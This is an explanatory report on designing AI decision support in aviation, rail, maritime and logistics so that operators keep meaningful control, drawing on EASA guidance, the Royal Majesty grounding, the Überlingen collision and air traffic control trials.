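# Keeping people in control of AI decision support in transport: design, staff training and scenario testing

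## What AI decision support does in transport, and why a person in the loop is not enough

Decision support is software that gives a person information, a warning, a set of options or a recommendation for a decision they have to make. Transport has used simple forms for decades, such as the stall warning in a cockpit. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. They contribute more to the decision by providing forecasts, rankings and proposed actions. The person who uses such a system at work is the operator, and the airline, railway or shipping line that employs them is the operating organisation.

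Railway traffic controllers decide which train goes first after a delay, and software can now propose a running order to them. Road traffic managers watch large numbers of cameras with the help of programs that flag a stopped vehicle or a probable crash. A ship's officer may get a suggested change of course to keep clear of another vessel. Logistics dispatchers work from computer-generated plans that show which lorry carries which load, and in what order.

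In aviation the operators are mainly pilots and air traffic controllers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a study from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes three prototypes that licensed pilots and controllers can try in simulation. One helps a crew choose another airport in bad weather, taking into account runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections. Another points a lone pilot to the instruments that matter during the 20 seconds or so of muddled thinking that can follow a sudden shock. The third handles repetitive tasks for a controller who runs an airport tower remotely.

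The airport adviser keeps the crew in the loop because nothing happens until a person decides or consents. The tower assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, so the controller is on the loop, monitoring the system and able to step in. People use both terms loosely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not use them in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, and expects any applicant who does to define them. It instead gives each system an AI level from 0 to 3, based on how much the system decides or does.

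A system's operational domain is the set of conditions (traffic, weather, place, equipment) in which it is meant to work. Outside that domain, its advice may look the same but be much less useful.

### Five conditions of meaningful control

An operator's consent is meaningful only if the operator could have refused for a good reason and had the refusal take effect. That requires information, time, skill, authority and technical means. An operator who has all five has meaningful control. If any is missing, control is nominal, because the operator signs for a decision that the system's output has determined.

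Information means evidence other than the advice itself. A train controller who sees "hold the 08:14", but not that a late freight train is the reason, can only accept the advice or guess whether it is right. Advice from a machine-learning system is harder to check. According to the EUROCONTROL study, pilots will not be able to follow how such a system reached its answer, however much theoretical training they have, unless its designers add a layer of explanation.

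Operators need time to understand a situation as well as time to act on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once cannot do this and must act on minimal information. A remote supervisor with ten seconds to deal with a vehicle stopped at an unfamiliar junction will most likely approve whatever the system recommends.

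Skill is the ability to tell good advice from bad and to do the job without the advice. An officer who has only ever followed suggested courses will recognise a dangerous one late or not at all.

Staff can lose the authority to override a system even when no formal rule forbids it. If a dispatcher must justify every departure from the computed plan in writing but can accept the plan without explanation, the dispatcher is still free to refuse it but will seldom do so. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She used the example to show how much workers value their skill, but it also shows that operators can have a working manual control they are not allowed to use.

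Means are the controls and instruments a person needs to change the outcome after rejecting the AI's recommendation. A traffic manager may know that a signal plan is wrong and have the authority to replace it, but still fail if the next automatic update overwrites the correction. Means also include displays. Bainbridge worried about operators who practise on computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency.

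### How attention fails

An operator can have all five and still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). These errors need different defences because an operator can question a recommendation on the screen but has nothing to question when an alarm is missing.

In practice, the result is over-reliance, where the operator accepts an output they should have rejected. Reliance itself is not a fault, because a system nobody relied on would be useless, and under EASA's definitions an end user can depend on a system and still exercise oversight.

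Complacency means checking a system less carefully after it has performed well for a long time. It is hard to correct because it is partly reasonable. If a system has been right for three years, each further check will most likely find nothing, and the operator has other work to do. But this means operators are checking least carefully when a rare failure occurs.

Checking also depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. EASA takes its definition from the researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 called these three parts perception, comprehension and projection. A controller can have perception without the other two, for example by seeing every aircraft on the display but not noticing that two of them will meet.

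Workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's attention, can be too low or too high. Operators with too little to do lose focus, while those with too much have no capacity left to check the system's advice, which can itself add to their workload. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another experiment, by Ephrath and Young, people did better by hand on a single control task but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to mean that help is best kept for periods of high workload.

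### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that operators tend to become less capable as they gain experience with an automated system, so experience is unlikely to offset these weaknesses. She was writing mainly about process industries, with examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including two very hard ones, noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over when it has.

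Taking over manual control takes practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. But physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice again. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, which means they need above-average skill and a lighter workload at a time when they are out of practice and busier than usual.

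Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may require a written log to force attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, using more variables and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

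The first people to supervise a new system are usually former manual operators, who rely on skills that their successors will never acquire. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument may not fully apply to AI in transport. She was reasoning from small experiments and the plants of her day, and she allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Her argument does not show that automation makes transport more dangerous overall, but it does weaken any safety case that assumes without evidence that the operator is a dependable backup. Aviation has some experience of the problem. According to the EUROCONTROL study, glass cockpits, which replaced dials with computer screens, at first brought a spate of "automation-assisted accidents". Machine learning adds a difficulty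 that Bainbridge did not face, because an analyst could at least read the rules of conventional automation.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the whole voyage. The case involved no AI, but the ship had an autopilot that followed a programmed track and used GPS position data to correct for wind and current.

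The ship left its pier at 12:03 on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment beforehand and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with the position from Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. At about 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connector. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where crew could kick it or trip over it, but the NTSB could not establish what had damaged it. The signal came back briefly, then failed for good at about 13:12.

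Without satellite signals, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known point, the compass heading and the measured speed, with no correction for drift. The unit signaled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch, and the small letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. That display was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The unit also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected the alarm.

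The unit also flagged its data as invalid. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, assumed that any connected device would read the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the flag because its designers expected a failed GPS unit to send blank fields or a frozen position. The autopilot therefore kept steering by dead-reckoned positions as though they came from satellites.

The officers relied on the remaining alarm, which sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. With the antenna disconnected, both positions came from the same compass and speed measurement, so they matched until the ship reached the shoal.

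Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track at an average of roughly half a knot. The error grew for about 33 and a half hours, across successive watches. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours is counted from departure.) The officers plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the fixes from the GPS, so the chart was bound to match the screen. Like the log Bainbridge described, this routine did not make the officers notice the problem.

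They also knew from earlier voyages what a GPS failure looked like. The signal had dropped out for minutes at a time, the map on the radar screen had jumped about, and the position alarm had usually sounded. This time the map was steady and the alarm silent. The NTSB called the habit of watching the backup warning instead of the instrument it backs up "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

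Several checks would have revealed the error:

| Check | What it would have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letters SOL and DR on the GPS unit | The position no longer came from satellites | The officers read coordinates off the unit and missed the letters |
| Loran-C | The ship's true position | The chief officer and navigator spoke of comparisons; the NTSB concluded that nobody made a deliberate cross-check |
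| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, about 19:20 | The buoy was the wrong one | The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected it and could not confirm it by eye because of glare; it was probably a buoy marking a wreck |
| Second buoy | Its absence | The second officer did not see it and reported that he had |
| Lookouts' reports, from about 20:30 | High red lights on Nantucket, not normally visible from the lanes; later, blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
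| Radar on its 12-mile range | Nantucket itself | The second officer had reduced the range to 6 miles |
| Depth alarm | Water far too shallow for the planned route, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |

The master asked about the second buoy twice, by telephone at about 21:45 and on the bridge at about 22:00, and both times the second officer said that he had seen it. The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The display had led him into an error of commission, as it had led the chief officer when he accepted the first buoy. Not reading the letters on the GPS unit was an error of omission.

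At about 22:20 the ship veered and heeled. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than ten miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship struck at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond.

The officer on watch always had the authority and the means to take the wheel, and he did when he finally became alarmed. But he lacked information he needed, because the console where he worked did not show that the source of the position had changed. He also had limited skill with the system. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no classroom or simulator sessions, and the NTSB thought he had probably had very little experience of malfunctions. The officers had more than a day to find the error, but only about five minutes left once they knew something was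 wrong.

In its probable cause, the NTSB listed the crew's over-reliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on several cues, the company's training, and the design of the system and its procedures. The second officer also gave the master false answers, which better equipment would not have fixed. Still, the NTSB concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly integrated with the people using it. It described the officers as, in effect, "sailing the map display". STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

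Regulators now face the same problem with systems that are much harder to inspect. In a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation chiefs in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) states: "Simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It calls for a clear and workable human role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery all settled. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

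## Deciding what the AI does and what the person decides

Whether an operator can realistically carry out a role depends on the decision. An air traffic controller may have ten minutes to choose a better route for an aircraft but only half a minute to keep it clear of another one, so a division of work that suits the first decision can be useless for the second. Designers therefore have to divide the work between the operator and the AI separately for each decision, and do so early, because the division determines what the operator needs to see on the screen and practise in training.

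### From a job to a list of decisions

EASA expects an applicant to start by naming everyone who will use the system, along with their responsibilities and the skills the design assumes they have. The applicant then sets out the goals and main tasks each user will pursue with the system's help. Operators' representatives should take part from planning through to approval. The applicant also writes scenarios of daily work, including some in which the system performs badly. These scenarios show whether the division of tasks between people and the AI is complete, because the designer has to say who does the job when the advice is missing.

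Each decision then breaks into four stages, which the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in 2000 and EASA used to build its AI levels. Information acquisition means sensing and recording data. Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, such as where a train will be in five minutes. Decision-making means choosing one of several options, and action implementation means carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

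When pilots have to choose another airport, for example, software can do the first two stages. The pilots make the choice, because they may know things the data leave out, such as that a passenger needs a hospital. They then ask for a clearance and enter the new route themselves. An error at an early stage passes into all the later ones, as the ship's wrong position did on the Royal Majesty.

### Five ways to share a decision

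For each decision on the list, the designer picks a pattern for sharing it between the software and a person. The five common patterns differ in how much the software does before a person has to act.

| Pattern | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Show information | The operator keeps using their own judgement and can compare the display with other evidence | The operator still does all the choosing, and has more to read |
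| Rank options | Saves the search and keeps alternatives in view | An option missing from the list is hard to notice, and operators may pick the top one from habit |
| Recommend and wait for consent | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Consent can become routine, and the action waits while the operator is busy |
| Act unless vetoed | Work goes on while the operator attends to something else | Silence counts as agreement, whether or not the operator has looked |
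| Take over tasks the operator hands over | Frees attention for the remaining work | The operator loses track of those tasks and may get them back at a bad moment |

Consent and veto rules both show the operator a proposal and a button, but if an inattentive operator does nothing, a consent rule blocks the action and a veto rule lets it go ahead. The designer should therefore ask whether a wrong action or no action would be worse. A train waiting at a red signal is safe, so software can wait for consent before sending it forward. When two aircraft are on converging paths, the danger grows with every second spent waiting for consent.

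Handing over tasks requires a clear boundary between the person's tasks and the system's. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and does not touch the throttle. At any moment, each task belongs to either the person or the system, not both. EASA also separates all the tasks the system may ever receive from those it holds at a given time. The full set should stay fixed, but the tasks the system holds can change, for example between climb and cruise. The designer has to decide whether they change by a plan set beforehand or by agreement during the flight.

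### Where the patterns fall on EASA's scale

EASA sorts systems by the authority the software takes from the person. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other's approval.

| AI level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | Patterns that fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct user | None of the five |
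| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | Show information |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Rank options; recommend and wait, where the operator then acts |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the operator's direction | Full | Recommend, then carry out after consent; act unless vetoed, where the operator can cross-check every decision; take over tasks by a fixed plan |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions with relative independence, under supervision | Partial | Act unless vetoed, or take over tasks, with the division changing in real time |
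| 3A | Decides and acts | Limited, after an alert | Operator overrides only when safety or security requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | None |

A pilot who accepts or corrects a suggested radio frequency is using a Level 1B system. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is Level 2A. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot in ordinary language and rearranges the work during the flight. Its example of Level 3A is a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, because cockpits today have nothing like a system that takes the initiative and negotiates.

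The level applies to the whole system and does not change in service. A system that does several things takes the level of the most advanced one, and if in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. EASA also warns against splitting a system into small functions when classifying it, because functions the operator was never meant to oversee can push the level too high. The designer can still use the four-stage split to decide who does what, then classify the system by its main task.

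EASA's guidance is unclear about the common case in which software carries out an action after the operator consents. In one place, EASA says that the user implements all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at that level and calls it irrelevant to the classification. Elsewhere, EASA puts automatic execution of the user's own decision in Level 2A and gives the example of an assistant that configures an aircraft for landing. Under the rule about doubt, a designer should treat this case as 2A.

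A low level does not guarantee that the operator has control. A Level 1B adviser that gives the operator ten seconds to respond may leave less choice than a Level 2A system that shows its planned action five minutes in advance. The levels describe who has the right to decide, and a separate calculation is needed to show whether the operator has time to use that right.

### A time budget

Two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, each at 450 knots, and are 20 nautical miles apart when the software detects the conflict. Controllers must keep them at least 5 miles apart. The gap closes at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute, so without any action they come within 5 miles after 60 seconds and collide after 80.

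The controller does not have 60 seconds, because a turn takes time to work. If both aircraft turn right by 30 degrees, geometry gives the distance at which they will pass:

passing distance = distance apart at the turn × sin 30° = half the distance apart at the turn

If the aircraft could turn instantly, they would have to do so by second 40, when they are 10 miles apart, to pass 5 miles apart. At 450 knots and 25 degrees of bank, an airliner turns at a little over one degree a second, so a 30-degree turn takes about 27 seconds and has the same effect as an instant turn made about 14 seconds after it begins. The crews must therefore start turning by about second 26. Changing height instead allows only about four more seconds, because an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute needs 30 seconds to gain the required 1,000 feet and would have to start by second 30.

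Suppose the software recommends the turns and waits for the controller. The times below are illustrations, and short ones.

| Step | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Controller notices the advice | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reads it | 5 s | 10 s |
| Checks it against the surrounding traffic | 10 s | 20 s |
| Instructs both crews and hears them repeat it | 10 s | 30 s |
| Crews begin to turn | 5 s | 35 s |

The crews begin to turn nine seconds too late. The aircraft will probably miss each other, but the system has not kept them 5 miles apart.

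If the software sends the instructions itself unless the controller vetoes them, it has to start at second 11, because sending them and getting the crews to respond still takes 15 seconds. The controller needs 20 seconds to notice, read and check the advice, and perhaps two more to press the veto button. Even without the check, the controller would need 12 seconds, so the only way to veto in time would be to reject the advice unread.

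In general, a veto is real only if

latest moment for action − time to carry it out ≥ time to notice, read, check and stop it

With these figures the left side is 11 seconds and the right side is 22. The aircraft close one mile every four seconds, so detecting the conflict about three miles earlier would make the two sides equal. If the controller is talking to another crew for 20 seconds, the system would need to detect the conflict another five miles earlier. Designers should allow for a busy controller, since conflicts are more likely in heavier traffic.

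For EASA, a strong prerequisite of Level 2 is that the user can intervene in every decision or action. A system with the veto described here does not meet this requirement, whatever options its screen shows. The designer can make the software warn earlier. If it finds the same conflict eight minutes before the aircraft breach minimum separation, they are still 125 miles apart, and the controller can spend two minutes checking. Alternatively, the designer can state that the software decides and seek approval on that basis.

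### Slow decisions, and many of them

Most transport decisions leave enough time for a person to consider an AI's proposal. Airline dispatchers, for example, plan flights and monitor them in the air. Alaska Airlines adopted Flyways AI, made by Airspace Intelligence, in 2021. The system looks for better routes around weather and congestion and proposes them to the dispatcher, who accepts or rejects each one. A delayed answer usually burns some extra fuel. The captain and air traffic control must also agree before an aircraft in flight changes its route, so several people can reject a poor proposal. An AI that recommends and waits for consent therefore suits this work well.

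Rail traffic control lies in between. When a late train and another train are heading for the same junction, the controller has to decide which goes first, and may have ten or fifteen minutes to do so. Signalling keeps the trains apart in either order, so a bad choice usually causes only delay. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management, studies two versions of this job. In one the AI reschedules the trains automatically, and in the other it helps a human controller do so. Both are defensible because the usual harm is delay, although a controller who only watches the automatic version will lose practice, as Bainbridge warned.

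A freight planner may have an evening to assign the next day's loads, but the number of decisions can use up that time. If software proposes 400 assignments and the planner has an hour, each gets nine seconds (again an illustration), which is less than the controller had for the aircraft. A planner asked to approve all 400 would click through them without properly checking. The planner has more control if the software carries out the routine assignments and holds back those that break a limit the planner has set, such as a delivery window missed by more than an hour or a driver close to the end of a legal shift. If it holds back 20, the planner has three minutes for each. Setting the limits then becomes the main human decision, and somebody has to review them, because the planner never sees an assignment that wrongly passes them.

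### Trials of shared control

Research on sharing tasks during live control comes mainly from air traffic control, where Europe is short of about 700 controllers. Two controllers normally share a sector, or block of airspace. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) first tried to let one person do both jobs with the help of advisory tools. Böhm, Meier and colleagues report in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that this worked in simulation up to 80% of the sector's declared capacity, but that the many new tools added to the workload. DLR then built a digital controller, DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller), which gives instructions to aircraft itself. It handles the flights within its abilities and leaves the others to the person. The change of plan suggests that limiting an AI to advice is not always the cautious choice, because a person has to read and judge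 every piece of advice.

According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's specified maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports the same result as 125% of declared capacity in validation exercises with European controllers, and describes the handling as safe and efficient. Neither announcement names the study behind the figure or reports how many controllers took part, how often aircraft came too close, or how much traffic a human team managed in the same simulator. The figure shows that the arrangement can work in a simulation, but it is not yet enough to support raising a sector's limit.

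Böhm and colleagues tested only the screen on which DIRC asks the person for help. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts looked at a still picture of traffic, heard a tone, dealt with a request from DIRC and then looked back at the picture, which had meanwhile changed. They took about 19 seconds to handle a request on either of two designs. They noticed the change in 67% of cases with a display modelled on paper flight strips and in 63% with a separate radar-like display. The rates were 100% and 88% in the conflict scenario, and 56% and 38% when the request concerned a new route for one aircraft.

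The evidence is limited because only ten people took part, they looked at still images, and the type of change differed between scenarios. Even so, 19 seconds is most of the 26 seconds available in the head-on case, and in about a third of the trials the person returned to a changed picture without noticing what had changed.

In the same test, DIRC controlled all aircraft above flight level 365 (about 36,500 feet) and the person controlled those below. Participants liked the simplicity of a fixed line but found it complicated and unnecessary in an emergency, when the person has to act quickly. They also did not expect DIRC to solve complex situations and preferred to handle the aircraft involved themselves.

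Returning an aircraft to the controller needs as much care in design as handing it to the software. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student research report at DLR, compared ways for DIRC to return aircraft in three situations: a conflict it cannot solve, the failure of its altitude module, and a pilot's request for a new altitude. Experts judged prototypes in a workshop. Diedrich concludes that the system should return both aircraft in a conflict at the same time and that a countdown helps to show when the handover begins. Sharing control of one aircraft between the controller and the software brought no advantage. The evidence is expert opinion about prototypes, but the advice on conflicts makes sense because a controller who receives only one of the two aircraft can move only that one, while the software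 may be moving the other.

#### CODA and the HAIKU remote tower

The European project CODA takes a more cautious approach. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) divides a controller's work into preventing collisions, which the software never takes over, and keeping traffic orderly, which it may partly take over. CODA has three modes. In manual mode, the software only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends actions and waits for confirmation. In the third, which gives it the most autonomy, it starts a task and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The controller can interrupt or reverse any of these actions.

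CODA chooses the mode itself, based on the traffic, the tasks and estimates of the controller's mental state, both now and in the near future. Researchers call this adaptive automation, and use the term adaptable automation when the person changes the mode. Adaptive automation can relieve a controller who is too busy to ask for help, but it must reliably detect when the controller is that busy.

Veyrié and colleagues drew limits from structured workshops with expert controllers on what the software may take over, when modes may change, how much notice the controller gets of a change, and how much explanation comes with it. The workshops show what controllers would accept, but Veyrié and colleagues make no claim about performance.

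*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a simulation that examined performance, held in Madrid on 17–21 March 2025. Four controllers handled realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. For technical reasons, the prototype handed over whole flights instead of separate tasks, and a yellow circle marked the flights the AI managed. On the low setting, the controller approved each proposed handover. On the high setting, the software assigned flights to itself, and the controller could take them back. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and came in two sharp peaks in a third.

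Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and measurably fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. The sector handled no more aircraft than before. The software predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended to stay flat. This is a problem because the system changes modes based on these predictions.

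The trial involved only four people over five days, and Bonelli does not separate the results by setting, so it remains unclear whether consent or veto worked better. Handing over whole flights also makes CODA's own boundary harder to maintain. A flight that crosses the sector far from any other can go to the software without raising a question of separation, but once another aircraft comes near, the software is managing part of a possible conflict.

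HAIKU, the European research project that built the cockpit assistants and the remote tower assistant described earlier, uses a veto for routine tower tasks. The controller steps in when something unusual happens, for instance when a landing aircraft breaks off its approach or fails to leave the runway. These cases also leave the least time to step in, so the veto is most useful for uneventful tasks, which need it least. A designer could have the assistant stop and return the task at the first sign of either event. The project also produced 165 design requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Teams working on three prototypes found the requirements usable, which is evidence about the design process but so far little evidence about safety.

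Results from one of these systems may not hold for another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five kinds of team, which differ in how much members depend on each other and who leads. A finding about controllers who approve each handover is therefore of little use to a designer whose controllers share a sector with a digital colleague.

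### Überlingen and the rule for conflicting advice

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft, tells the pilots to climb or descend, and coordinates the instructions to the two aircraft so that they move apart.

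The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. He saw the problem late and told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS instructions either crew had received. Both aircraft descended and collided.

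Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in its 2004 report that the rules on TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, were incomplete and partly contradictory. A crew with a few seconds to choose between TCAS and a controller had no clear rule to follow. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, and controllers must not redirect an aircraft once its crew has reported a TCAS instruction.

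TCAS instructions take priority over an air traffic controller's because they coordinate both aircraft, which works only if both pilots obey, and because TCAS issues them when there is no time left to negotiate. These reasons don't apply to an AI adviser that has only one aircraft's route or that advises minutes earlier. For most of the systems in this section, the operator's instruction should take priority over the AI's, and a last-second collision warning should take priority over both.

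The rule also has to cover what information each party has. At Überlingen, the Zurich controller could not have corrected himself, because nothing on his screen showed the TCAS orders. If DIRC instructs one aircraft and a person instructs another, each needs to receive the other's instruction before the crews act on it. Giving each aircraft, and each pair of aircraft in conflict, a single controller at any moment removes most of the need to choose between instructions. Designers should write procedures for the remaining cases and rehearse them, since the crews at Überlingen had well under a minute to respond.

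### Does keeping a person as decider only shift the blame?

Critics argue that companies keep a person in charge so that somebody can take the blame when the software fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EASA's scale gives this concern some support, because the operator has only partial authority at Level 2B, yet EASA holds that the user at Level 2 always remains accountable for the operation.

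The criticism is right about any arrangement that gives the person less time than the task needs. An operator with 11 seconds for a 22-second job has not decided anything, and a log entry showing an unused veto is evidence about the design. But the criticism is wrong as a general claim, because a dispatcher with 20 minutes, independent weather data and the freedom to refuse does change the outcome. Taking people out of such work would remove a working check and still leave open who is responsible for the result.

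Responsibility for each decision should depend on who controls it. An operator who has the time and information to refuse can answer for the choice. Otherwise, the design documents should state that the software decides and name the manufacturer or operating organisation as responsible. EASA published draft guidance on Level 3 systems in June 2026, and it suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. Applicants should also answer this question for Level 2 systems.

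Investigators and courts can look beyond the last person in the chain, as they did after the Überlingen collision, but a formal division of responsibility does not determine whom people blame. The BFU criticised the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide, for tolerating a single controller on duty at night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its employees of negligent homicide. By then, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller.

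Companies also have a reason to choose optimistic figures. The figures in a time budget, such as "5 seconds to notice", determine whether the veto counts as real, and the manufacturer and the operating organisation both gain if it does. Someone other than the designer should therefore measure these times with ordinary operators on busy shifts.

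## Designing advice that an operator can check

An operator can check advice only against other evidence, so the speed of the check depends partly on what the designer shows beside the advice. If a screen that tells a pilot to divert to Hanover also shows the flying time, the fuel left on landing and the state of the runway, the pilot can check each of these, but not factors the software does not use.

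In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put professional pilots in this position. Their simulated flight from Sharm El Sheikh is about an hour from landing in Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport for several hours. The software recommends Hanover, the usual substitute, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. Other flights bound for Hamburg will also divert to Hanover, which is running out of room, but the software has no data on that traffic.

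### What the screen has to show

To judge the Hanover recommendation, a pilot needs to know the goal, data and trade-off behind it, the software's confidence, and whether the situation is within the operational domain.

The goal matters because it changes with the situation. After a passenger's heart attack, the crew wants to reach a good hospital quickly. After the Hamburg closure nobody is in danger, and the airline mainly wants to get its passengers close to home. If the software is working towards a different goal from the pilot's, the pilot will not find out by checking the runway length.

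Operators need to know the source, time and exact meaning of the data. EASA gives the example of two pilots who get their weather data from different sources and must know this before they can agree. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 17 of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. Designers who focus on explaining the algorithm may therefore be answering a question few pilots ask.

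A trade-off shows what the recommended option gains and gives up. The software left Berlin off its list because the weather there was slightly worse, including a slightly wet runway. If the screen shows this, the pilot can decide that a slightly wet runway is acceptable at an airport with room.

### EASA's five attributes of an explanation

EASA separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", the explanations a user needs while working. Its 2024 concept paper adds nothing new at Level 1A, where existing rules on display design are enough. From Level 1B upwards, the applicant decides how much explanation each relevant output needs and designs the explanation to have five attributes. The last column illustrates them with the Hamburg case.

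| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Hamburg diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | A clear, unambiguous form that makes sense within the operator's task | "Runway wet, braking medium to good" instead of a score of 0.62 |
| Relevant | The operator can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate | Time, fuel, runway and a note that traffic data are missing |
| Right level of detail | Detail that suits the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and their trust in the system | Two lines in an urgent case, the full table when the crew has an hour |
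| Timely | A planned moment for the explanation, with more on request | Main reasons appear with the advice, the rest at a tap |
| Valid | An explanation that is valid for each output | The reasons shown are the ones that put Hanover first |

A long explanation takes attention from an operator who may have little to spare. EASA lets the designer set the level of detail, the operator choose it, or the system adapt it within fixed limits. It also suggests, plausibly, that operators who trust the system might accept less detail. Reducing detail as trust grows would still be a poor rule for an adaptive display, because the operators who trust the system most are also the least likely to check it. A designer can shorten the reasons and still keep warnings about missing data, low confidence and the edge of the operational domain at every setting.

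EASA wants the information to come before any action that affects the operation. For example, if software can lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA also holds that real-time explanations don't help the operator in time-critical situations. That is reasonable for a collision warning that the crew must follow, but not for advice that waits for consent, because an operator who sees the reasons only afterwards cannot use them to refuse. If there is no time to give reasons, the designer should treat the decision as the software's.

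Validity is the hardest attribute to demonstrate, and the 2024 paper suggests a method for each of the other four but none for validity. Some techniques explain a complex model after the event by using a simplified approximation of it, which can be plausible but wrong. One practical test is to change the factor that the explanation presents as decisive. If the explanation for Berlin's low ranking is its weather, improving the weather in the test data should raise Berlin's ranking. If it does not, the explanation is invalid.

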